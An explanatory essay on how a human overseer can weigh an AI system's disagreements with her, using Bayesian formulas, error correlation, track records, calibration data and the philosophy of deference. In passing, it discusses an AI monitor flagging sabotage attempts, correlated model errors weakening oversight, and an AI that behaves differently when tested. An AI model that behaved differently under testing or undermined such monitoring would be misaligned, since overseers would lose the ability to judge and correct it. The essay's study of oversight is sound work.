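The 10% disagreement rate in this example is invented. If the overseer and the AI made errors independently, they would disagree on about 27% of sentences, and the formula would again give 0.63.

Shared errors strengthen the AI's case when it disagrees with people. Shi and colleagues show algebraically that if both accuracies stay fixed while the errors overlap more, the share of questions that only the AI gets right and the share that only the people get right fall by the same amount. With independent errors, these shares are 17.0% and 9.9%. At a disagreement rate of 10%, both have fallen by about 8.5 percentage points, to 8.5% and 1.5%. Because the AI's share was larger to begin with, the equal drop leaves the AI right in a greater proportion of the remaining disagreements.

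Agreement becomes less reassuring at the same time, because more of it consists of shared mistakes. With the same two accuracies:

| Share of sentences on which they disagree | Chance the AI is right when they disagree | Chance both are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (no shared errors) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 27% (independent errors) | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
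| 7% (the AI is right whenever the raters are) | 1.00 | 0.87 |

If an AI system is the better judge, an overseer who rarely disagrees with it should take the occasional contradiction seriously, because that is where she is most likely to be wrong. Their frequent agreement doesn't show that all is well, since there may be errors that neither of them noticed.

The more two judges' errors overlap, the more often the better judge is right when they disagree. If the raters and the fact-checker disagreed on 20% of the low-confidence sentences, the AI would be right in only 23% of those disagreements, compared with 38% if their errors were independent. If both judges are equally accurate, each has an even chance of being right in a disagreement, however much their errors overlap.

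The effect was small in Shi and colleagues' data, because the two sides were nearly equal. Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3% of the questions and the human committees on 62.5%. Independent errors would have left exactly one side right on 46% of questions, with Sonnet right in 53% of those cases. In fact exactly one side was right on 28% of questions, and Sonnet was right in 55% of those. (Some of the questions had more than two possible answers, so both sides could also give different wrong answers.)

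An overseer can measure d by counting disagreements, without finding out who was right. To measure a and h, she needs to know the correct answers, and a short record leaves both uncertain. All three numbers should come from people who work the way she does. When Shi and colleagues showed raters several candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for committees without help. The raters were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, an overseer who reads the AI's answer before forming her own shouldn't rely on figures from people who worked alone.

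### False alarms and rare events

A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that an AI system errs mostly in one direction. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, Sonnet and a human committee judged whether an AI assistant had been deceptive in its final message. In the part about insider trading, Sonnet alone saw deception in 35 cases, and the committee was right in 31 of them. The committee alone saw deception in only two cases, and Sonnet was right in both. Both raised false alarms, but Sonnet raised far more. An overseer should therefore weigh a contradiction by the AI's record in disagreements of the same kind.

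Even an unbiased alarm is usually false if the event is rare enough. Suppose an AI monitor flags 95% of sabotage attempts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of harmless actions (its specificity), and 1 in every 1,000 actions is sabotage. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are sabotage, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

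The formula for independent errors avoids the base-rate trap if the overseer includes her own accuracy. The trap is to assume that each alarm is 95% likely to be real because the monitor is right about 95% of all actions. An overseer who assumed that every action was harmless would be right 99.9% of the time, so h = 0.999. With a = 0.95, the AI's chance of being right when it contradicts her is again about 2%.

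Ignoring the alarm would also be a mistake. It multiplies the odds of sabotage by 19, from 1:999 to 19:999, and the resulting chance of about 2% may well justify a closer look. That chance depends heavily on how common sabotage is. If 1 in every 20 actions were sabotage, the same alarm would be right half the time.

### Combining two credences

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how confident each side is. If the AI also gives a probability, the overseer can use it, and she can use her own credence in place of her average accuracy. To apply Bayes' rule, she would then need to know how likely the AI is to give each possible figure if the claim is true and if it is false. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) accept this standard as correct but think it is too demanding for real people. They compare two shortcuts.

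The simpler one is to average. If the overseer's credence in a claim is 0.7 and the AI's is 0.1, the average is 0.4. Easwaran and colleagues prefer a rule they call upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", which multiplies the odds. For credences p and q:

new credence = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The overseer's odds are 7:3 and the AI's are 1:9. Upco multiplies them to get 7:27, a credence of about 0.21. Under either rule she should now think the claim is probably false, but upco moves her much further.

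Upco gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the AI is q/(1 − q) times as likely to give a credence of q when the claim is true as when it is false. A credence of 0.1 would then be nine times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. The yes-or-no formula for independent errors is a case of upco with accuracies in place of credences, which makes it easy to adjust for a particular question. If a rater is 95% sure of her answer, and is usually right when she is that sure, she can use 0.95 as h. A contradiction from the fact-checker with 87.7% accuracy would then have only a 27% chance of being correct.

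The two rules differ most obviously when the AI has found no relevant evidence. Suppose the overseer's probability is 0.9 and the AI's is 0.5. Averaging would lower hers to 0.7, although she has learned nothing against her view, while upco would leave it at 0.9.

The result of averaging also depends on the order in which people compare opinions. Easwaran and colleagues describe three people with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If the person at 0.3 averages with the person at 0.5 and then with the person at 0.8, she ends up at 0.6. In the opposite order, she ends up at 0.525. Under upco she reaches about 0.63 either way.

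Upco treats the two judges symmetrically, so Easwaran and colleagues regard it as a version of the equal weight view. They suggest that philosophers' choice of examples has tended to make them equate that view with averaging. In many of these examples, one person is as confident that a claim is true as the other is that it is false, so Upco and averaging both give 0.5.

### When a lower credence is good news

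Under upco, the new credence can be higher than either of the original two, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct, and an equally good colleague who worked it out separately is 96% confident. The two are unlikely to have settled on the same wrong dose, and upco raises the first doctor's credence to more than 0.998, whereas averaging would lower it slightly.

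An overseer should therefore check which side of the neutral point an AI's credence is on before treating it as opposition. If she is at 0.8 and the AI is at 0.7, the AI's credence is evidence for the claim, and upco would raise hers to about 0.90.

The overseer can update too far if she applies synergy to the wrong question. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people know that a coin is either fair or biased to land heads two times out of three. Each has separate evidence about which kind it is, and each has a credence of 0.6 that the next toss will be heads. Multiplying those odds gives 0.69, which is too high, since both know that the chance of heads is at most about 0.67. They should instead combine their credences that the coin is biased, which are also 0.6. That gives a credence of 0.69 that the coin is biased, which raises the credence in heads only to about 0.62.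 The same caution applies when an overseer and an AI both forecast something partly random, such as whether a patient will respond to a drug.

### When the starting point isn't 50%

Upco assumes that a judge with no specific evidence would start at 0.5, which is often false. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where it is sunny on 80% of days. None of them has seen a forecast, so each has a credence of 0.8 in sunshine. Upco would raise their credence to 0.98, although their only evidence is the same fact about the climate.

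The remedy is to divide out the shared starting odds, so that they count only once. For two judges:

new odds = overseer's odds × AI's odds / shared starting odds

Correcting for the starting odds can reverse the result. In the sabotage example, where 1 in every 1,000 actions is sabotage, suppose that the overseer and the AI have each found a different suspicious sign, and each now puts the chance of sabotage at 2%. Plain upco multiplies the two low credences and gives 0.04%, which is below the starting rate of 0.1% even though both signs point towards sabotage. Averaging gives 2%. But each sign has raised the odds about twentyfold, so after dividing by the starting odds of 1:999, the overseer should be at about 29%.

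### Counting the same evidence twice

Upco also assumes that the two credences come from separate evidence. Suppose a rater and a fact-checker both start at 0.5 and read the same article, which raises the odds of a claim to 4:1. The rater stops there, at 0.8. The fact-checker also finds a later correction and ends up at 0.4, or odds of 2:3. Upco would multiply 4:1 by 2:3 and put the rater at 0.73. But the fact-checker's 0.4 already takes the article into account, so this counts the article twice. Counting it once gives 0.4. The fact-checker has all the rater's evidence and more, so if the rater trusts its reasoning, she should adopt its credence. Easwaran and colleagues get the same result by using the rater's own credence as the shared starting point.

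Language models train on textbooks, papers and websites that their overseers may also have read, so their evidence probably overlaps, though it's hard to know how much. In the example, the rater should be at 0.73 if she and the fact-checker had separate evidence, and at 0.4 if the fact-checker had seen all her evidence. If she can't tell how much they share, she can work out both figures and see whether the difference would change what she does.

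In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue that people should combine their evidence instead of their credences. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10, so both estimate the chance of heads at 0.3. If they watched different tosses, together they have seen 33 heads in 110. If all of Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's, hers add no evidence. Someone given only the two estimates could not tell whether the tosses overlapped, or that Ahmed's estimate rests on ten times as much evidence.

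When the evidence is independent and the starting point is even, Babic and colleagues' method gives the same answer as upco. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) discuss a related result for opinions about objective chances, such as a coin's bias, where using upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. But when nobody can identify the overlap in evidence, as with most AI systems, Babic and colleagues say their method offers only a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable.

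Multiplying the odds is sometimes reasonable even when both parties have the same evidence. Christensen's two diners saw the same bill, but one diner's arithmetic slip doesn't make the other's more likely. Easwaran and colleagues think that upco, which multiplies the odds, works well in that case. An overseer and an AI who read the same scan may be in a similar position if they go wrong for unrelated reasons, but not if both learned from the same mislabelled scans.

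AI systems' errors tend to overlap with each other more than with people's, which limits how much an overseer can learn by asking more systems to settle a dispute. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise presents evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

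Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Easwaran and colleagues suggest handling correlated judges by raising each judge's odds to a power below 1, though they leave open whether any simple formula is right in general. Suppose an overseer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a sentence is inaccurate, and ten such models each have a credence of 0.6. Multiplying all ten odds would take her to 0.98. If she counts the models as 3.5 judges, by raising each model's odds to the power 0.35, she reaches only about 0.81.

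## What can a partial track record show?

An overseer can also estimate how often an AI system is right when it contradicts her by checking who was right in some of their past disagreements. This is more useful than knowing the AI's overall accuracy, because the same system can be usually right when it contradicts one overseer and usually wrong when it contradicts another. Suppose an AI answers 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A specialist gets 960 right and disagrees with the AI on 100, so the AI must have been right in 20 of those disagreements. A trainee gets 820 right and also disagrees with it on 100, so it must have been right in 90. The specialist should usually reject the AI's answer when they disagree, and the trainee should usually accept it, even though its overall accuracy is 90% in both cases. Checking only the disagreements also takes less work, because neither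 overseer has to check the 900 questions on which she agreed with the AI.

### Seven out of ten

Most overseers will have far fewer than 100 resolved disagreements. Suppose there are ten, and the AI was right in seven. The obvious estimate is 70%, but an AI that is right half the time could easily have a lucky run of seven. One standard way to allow for luck is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then apply Bayes' rule. If the AI was right in w out of n disagreements, the overseer's credence that it is right in the next one should be:

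(w + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 8/12, or about 0.67. There is a 95% chance that the AI's true success rate is between about 0.39 and 0.89, which is a wide range.

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An overseer who already knows something about the AI can add different numbers of each. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe priors this way in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, and note that adding more imaginary cases makes a belief harder to shift. The choice of prior still matters a lot when the record is this short. If she expected a 40% success rate based on a similar system, and counted that as four successes in ten imaginary cases, her credence after the ten real ones would be 11/20, or 0.55.

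If she has a single yes-or-no choice to make, and both mistakes would be equally bad, only the 0.67 matters. She should go with the AI, just as she would if the 0.67 came from 10,000 cases. If one mistake would be worse than the other, that would change how high the figure has to be before she acts on it, but the width of the range still wouldn't matter.

The width does affect how quickly she should change her mind. If the AI loses the next three disagreements, her credence should drop from 0.67 to 0.53. If it had instead won 70 out of 100, three losses would lower her credence only from 0.70 to 0.68.

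The uncertainty left by a short track record also matters if the overseer wants a rule, such as always siding with the AI. After seven successes in ten, there is still about an 11% chance that the AI is right in fewer than half of these disagreements. If so, by following the rule she would make on average about 140 more errors per 1,000 disagreements than if she always kept her own answer. It may well be worth settling a few more old disputes first.

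### How a record goes wrong

These calculations assume that the ten resolved disagreements are typical of the rest, which is often false because overseers tend to resolve the easy ones. Suppose there have been 100 disagreements. A quick web search settles 40 of them, and the AI was right in 32. The other 60 would need an expert, and the AI was right in only 27. The overseer sees an 80% success rate, but the AI's rate is 45% on the unresolved disagreements and 59% overall. Her next real dilemma will probably be like the unresolved ones, since she could look up the answer to an easy one.

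An overseer's decisions can also determine which outcomes she learns about. A physician who admits a patient because of an AI's cardiac alert will soon have test results. If she sends the patient home, she may never hear what happened. Her record will therefore consist mostly of alerts she found plausible enough to act on, and the AI may well do worse on the ones she ignored.

If an overseer has resolved 10 of 40 disagreements and the AI was right in 7 of them, she can be certain only that it was right in between 7 and 37 of the 40. She can get a much better estimate by choosing 10 at random and resolving those, however inconvenient they are.

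Someone also has to decide what the right answers were. If the overseer uses her own opinion, she is bootstrapping, and the AI will lose every dispute. She makes a less obvious version of the same mistake if she searches for evidence and stops at the first page that supports her.

Independent answer keys contain errors too. If a random 10% of the disputes have a wrong label, an AI that was right in 80% of them will appear to have been right in 74%. Random errors always pull the figure towards 50%. Labels can also be accurate overall but much less accurate on the disagreements, since a question that divides the overseer and the AI may well confuse the labellers. If 1,000 labels include 20 errors, and 15 of those are among the 100 disagreements, then 98% of all the labels are right but only 85% of the labels on disagreements are. And if the labellers had the same training as the overseer, they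 may share her mistakes and mark the AI wrong when it avoids them.

Even an accurate record can be about a system that is no longer in use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares it with the previous version, GPT-6.1 Sol. The new model scored 2 points higher on Artificial Analysis' general index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. An overseer would have had good reason to rely on the old model for such questions, but her record would have been misleading as soon as she switched to the new one.

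She can still use the old record but give it less weight. If the previous version was right in 70 out of 100 disagreements, she could count each disagreement as a tenth of a case, as if it had been right in 7 out of 10. Her estimate would barely change, but it would respond much faster to the new version's first few results. She has to judge how much less weight to give the old record. A system that behaves differently when tested would raise a more serious problem.

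### Which past cases count?

The ten past disagreements also mix different kinds of cases. Suppose six were about drug doses, with the AI right in five, and four were about scans, with the AI right in two. The new disagreement is about a scan. With a uniform prior, the AI's chance of being right is 0.67 based on the whole record, but 0.50 based on the scans alone. If only one of the four scans came from the same kind of machine as the new one, narrowing the comparison to that kind of machine would leave the overseer with a single case.

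This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the data don't determine which class to use. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many are unlike the new one, and narrowing the class to more relevant cases leaves too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

A reasonable compromise is to include the less similar cases but give them less weight. The estimated success rate from the dose disagreements alone is 0.75. If the overseer counts that as three successes in four imaginary cases, and adds the two successes in four real scans, she gets 5/8, or about 0.63. The better the AI's performance on doses predicts its performance on scans, the more weight the dose cases should get. If the two are unrelated, she should ignore the dose cases.

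She should also choose the classes before she knows the AI's answer. Otherwise, with only ten past cases, she can nearly always put the new one in some class ("scans of elderly patients, on a weekend") where the AI has done badly.

Common sense is a decent guide to which skills go together in a human colleague. It works less well for AI systems, which can be good at one task and bad at another that looks much the same. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) credits the term for this, "jagged technological frontier", to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who coined it in 2023 to describe GPT-4.

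AI systems' abilities are still uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 56% on one coding test, up from its predecessor's 37%, but 68% on another, down from 72%. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, an overseer who has seen the model do brilliant mathematics has learned little about whether it understood her request.

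### How people generalise from an AI's answers

People have to guess which of an AI's abilities go together, and several experiments have tested how well they do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks.

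For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, mistakes tended to influence them more than successes. A model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the responses predicted a 46% chance that people would update after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This difference may be rational, since failing an easy question can reveal more about a system than passing it.

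Some of the generalisations were reasonable by human standards but wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then used their fitted model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. For people who would use an AI whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored highest. For people who insisted on 99% confidence, it scored lowest, because its successes had made them too sure of it elsewhere. The gap was small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on these models. In an example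 from the paper, one AI can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second AI can do more, but a user who assumes it can do all of mathematics will get more wrong answers from it.

Other experiments suggest that people think of an AI as generally good or generally bad. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted an AI's.

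Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was different for each task. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses the data, each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, found out whether it was correct, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in future. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule required.

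Biswas and colleagues think rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because the participants didn't know how the AI's abilities were related, and an AI that is good at grammar may well be somewhat better at other things. The participants' slow updating is harder to defend. An overseer who began at 0.5 and moved only half as far as she should after seven successes in ten would reach 0.58 instead of 0.67. If she also carries over too much from other tasks, her opinion of an AI will depend too little on its record with the kind of question at hand.

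### What a firm answer is worth

Two AI systems that contradict an overseer equally firmly can deserve very different weight, because one may answer only when it knows while the other often guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for the firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory and are told to answer only if they are confident. A separate AI model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

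The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Among the questions the model failed to get right, the rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know.

In autumn 2026 the rates varied widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% for Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, and the published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 imply a higher rate of about 69%.

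A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Someone facing a contradiction needs to know how many of the answers a model does give are right. The firm's published scores make it possible to estimate this for four models, leaving out partially correct answers:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Share of answers given that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
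| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 76% |

Of the four models, Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but the answers it gives are the least reliable. Suppose an overseer is right 80% of the time on the questions a model chooses to answer, her errors are independent of the model's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. If Argon contradicts her, it has an 83% chance of being right and she has a 14% chance. If Fable 5.1 contradicts her, it has a 39% chance of being right and she has a 49% chance, so she should normally defer to Argon but not to Fable 5.1.

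These figures apply to hard questions that the models answer from memory. A model that can search the web may do much better, and one that hasn't been told to hold back may guess more. The figures also go out of date quickly. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its replacement, GPT-6 Astra.

A developer's own figures may be very different from these. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. The 2% and 51% figures need not contradict each other, because they come from different tests, but neither measures how often the model is wrong when it disagrees with an overseer.

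### Can the AI's stated confidence help?

An overseer can also ask an AI how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' stated confidence with their accuracy on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. One task was to predict the age at which someone would die. When the prediction had to be within a year of the truth, the models were 34% confident on average, but their real chance of success was about 10%.

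Disagreements probably involve more hard questions than agreements do. If so, an AI's stated confidence is likely to be most inflated in the cases where an overseer wants to use it.

Some models give much more accurate probabilities than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them about things no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random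 guessing. The worst, one of Google's newer models, scored 0.367.

Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, so an overseer shouldn't apply the numbers to a current system. Stated confidence also depends heavily on the prompt, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that a model's overconfidence varied from task to task.

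The models may contain better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracked fairly well whether their answers were right. Their stated confidence was almost unrelated to this pattern. Developers might be able to use the pattern, but most overseers see only the text a model produces.

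An overseer can still use stated confidence if she records it alongside each resolved disagreement. If the AI said "90%" in 20 of these and was right in 12, she should treat its next "90%" as roughly 60%. If it was right just as often when it said "70%", she can't use its confidence to decide whom to believe.

### The overseer's own record

When a yes-or-no dispute is resolved, the result tests the overseer as well as the AI, but outside such disputes the AI has usually been tested far more. Firms put thousands of questions to every new model, while many overseers have never had even 20 of their judgements checked. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models with a single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, against 82.7% for the most accurate model, yet had almost the same Brier score as the best two models.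 The volunteer must have been better than those two at recognising which answers were guesses, but with only one volunteer, we can't tell whether other people would be.

Suppose an overseer has been right in 16 out of 20 checked cases, and the AI in 1,600 out of 2,000. Both have scored 80%, but with a uniform prior, her true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92, while the AI's is almost certainly between 0.78 and 0.82. Her estimate of her own accuracy should therefore change faster when new results come in, but the difference in sample size is no reason to think she is better or worse than the AI. Worsnip's point about well-supported estimates would favour the AI here, unless its 2,000 cases are from a general benchmark and her 20 are from the job itself, since hers are then much closer to the question in dispute.

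The overseer's record can mislead in the same ways as the AI's. Doctors will look worse than they are if their hospital reviews only the cases that went visibly wrong, and better if nobody follows up the patients they sent home. An overseer also changes as she gains experience, gets tired, or comes to rely on the AI for work she used to do herself. Twenty years of reading scans may not help her much with a kind of scan that came into use last month.

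Her feeling of certainty needs checking too. As Michael and colleagues point out, psychologists found long ago that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as the models were. An overseer who feels 90% sure in a difficult dispute should find out how often she has been right when she felt that sure before. To do that, she has to write down her answer and her confidence before she sees the AI's answer, because afterwards she may not remember how sure she was.

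## Should the overseer ever set their own judgement aside entirely?

If an AI system has a long record of being right when it contradicts her, an overseer may wonder why her own opinion should count at all. Some philosophers think it shouldn't. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons for and against a claim, so you adopt the verdict and stop weighing the matter yourself. Lange calls the version for machines "AI preemptionism". The main alternative is the total evidence view of deference, on which the verdict is one weighty reason to combine with your own. (Kelly's view about peers has the same name, but it doesn't assume that either side is an authority.)

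### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski has applied it to belief. Suppose an AI is right on 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the overseer is right on 800, with independent errors. They disagree on 260, and the AI is right on 180 of those. The overseer will be right 900 times if she always adopts the AI's answer, but only about 850 times if she keeps her own in a random half of the disagreements.

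If she leans towards the AI without fully deferring, she will still contradict it sometimes, and unless she can tell when she is right, she will be wrong in about 69% of those cases. If she always follows it, she will make all 100 of its mistakes, some of which may look foolish afterwards, but she would make more by trying to avoid them.

### What a weaker judge can add

An overseer can often tell, at least a little, which of her disagreements with the AI she is right about. Suppose she feels certain about 200 of 1,000 questions and is right on 196 of them, and she is right on 604 of the other 800. The AI is right on 90% of each group. Alone, she would be right on 800 questions and the AI on 900. If she keeps her own answer when she feels certain and otherwise adopts the AI's, she will be right on 916.

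A defender of preemption can reply that the AI was never the authority on those 200 questions, because the overseer is the better judge of them. This reply is consistent, but it makes preemption much less useful, because she would still have to form her own opinion and notice how sure she was of it to find out whether she should ignore it.

The overseer's opinion can be useful even if the AI is the better judge of every question. Suppose the AI is always 90% likely to be right and she is always 80% likely to be right, with independent errors. The AI's answer is then 97% likely to be right when she agrees with it and 69% likely when she doesn't. She should adopt its answer in either case, but if she set her view aside, she would be 90% confident each time. Her expected Brier score would then be 0.090, compared with 0.075 if she took her view into account (lower is better). The difference could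 affect what she does. For example, a doctor might treat a patient at once at 97% but order another test at 69%.

The overseer's opinion adds nothing if the AI's output already reflects everything useful in it, as when the AI has all her evidence and weighs it better. She can test for this using past cases in which the AI was equally confident. Suppose the AI was 90% confident in 200 cases and was right in 180. If it was right in 135 of the 150 cases where she agreed and 45 of the 50 where she disagreed, it was right 90% of the time either way, and she should ignore her own view. If it was instead right in 142 of the cases where she agreed and 38 of those where she disagreed, its accuracy was about 95% when she agreed and 76% when she disagreed, so she should still take her own view into account.

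She may also doubt that the AI is the better judge. Suppose she is 90% sure that it is, its credence in a claim is 0.8 and hers is 0.3, and she has no evidence that it lacks. One simple rule is to weight the two credences by that confidence:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

She would move all the way to 0.8 only if she were certain that the AI is better. If she were 99% sure, she would end up at 0.795, which is almost indistinguishable from the 0.8 that preemption would give.

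### Lange's alternative

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities, because they are far more reliable than their users on some subjects. Majszak and Sartori likewise argue that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. Preemption is especially tempting with such systems because they don't get tired and, Lange thinks, are free of the social and economic pressures on human experts (although the companies that build them are not).

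Lange's objections to AI preemptionism are mostly old objections to preemption that he thinks apply more strongly when the authority is a machine. For example, any authority may have overlooked something that a non-expert knows, but an AI's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has already considered their reasons, so they never mention them.

People can also trust the wrong authority. Someone who relies on a bad human expert may eventually notice contradictions or sloppy methods. Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure, and that a system that also selects what people read can hide contrary evidence from them. This seems truer of an image classifier or a news feed than of a chatbot, which can contradict itself in plain English, though a chatbot that guesses fluently doesn't give its users much warning either.

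Finally, preemption requires people to set aside their own reasons, and an opaque system may give them none in return. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis doesn't understand the reasons for it. A preemptionist can fairly reply that understanding and accuracy are different goods, and that the doctor can keep thinking about the case as long as she doesn't rely on her conclusions. This reply is weaker against Lange's related worry about skill. If specialists always defer, they may lose the ability to notice when the system fails, which would eventually reduce accuracy too.

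Lange proposes that users defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

- The question is outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, as when a hospital uses a tool on children after testing it only on adults.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
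- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as the painkiller missing from the patient's file.

Lange's proposal is that the user defers unless one of the four grounds applies, which looks a lot like preemption. Suppose a doctor and a more reliable AI have read the same scan, only the AI sees a tumour, and none of the grounds applies. The doctor should defer under both Lange's rule and preemption. A preemptionist could also accept most of the exceptions, because a system outside its domain is no authority there, two authorities that disagree can't both replace her reasons, and Elga's guru formula already allows for missing evidence.

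How much the two views differ depends on what "defers" means. If it means adopting the AI's verdict outright, Lange's rule is preemption with a list of exceptions. But Lange also describes the AI's output as something to integrate with the user's own reasons. On that reading, the doctor gives the AI a lot of weight but might end up 69% confident in its answer instead of 90%. The views differ in practice on either reading, because under Lange's rule she has to keep examining cases herself. Otherwise she would rarely discover that one of the four grounds applied.

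A well-known objection to preemption shows how hard it is to set your own reasons aside. A doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski answers that the patient's belief that nobody should take so many pills is more likely to be true than the judgement that the doctor is reliable. The patient can therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority. That seems right, but it means the patient has used their own opinion about the pills to decide whether to defer to the doctor about them.

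Lange's four grounds also work better as reasons to re-examine the AI's answer than as conditions that automatically end deference. Suppose the AI is 95% confident, and the overseer knows a relevant fact that it missed. If the fact is twice as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the odds in favour of its answer fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%, so she should still accept the answer. Recurring errors by the AI don't justify going back to her own judgement either, if she makes even more of them.

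Lange expects that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to detect when one of the four grounds applies. Better performance alone doesn't meet these conditions. A system that only reads medical scans and has years of clinical checks might qualify even if a far more capable general model released last week does not.

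### Letting someone else decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference as preferring, whatever decision you face, to use someone else's probabilities rather than your own, even before you know what theirs are. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney. You use their probabilities but keep your own goals.

They show that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. If E is your own estimate, then for every quantity X and every threshold t:

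E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

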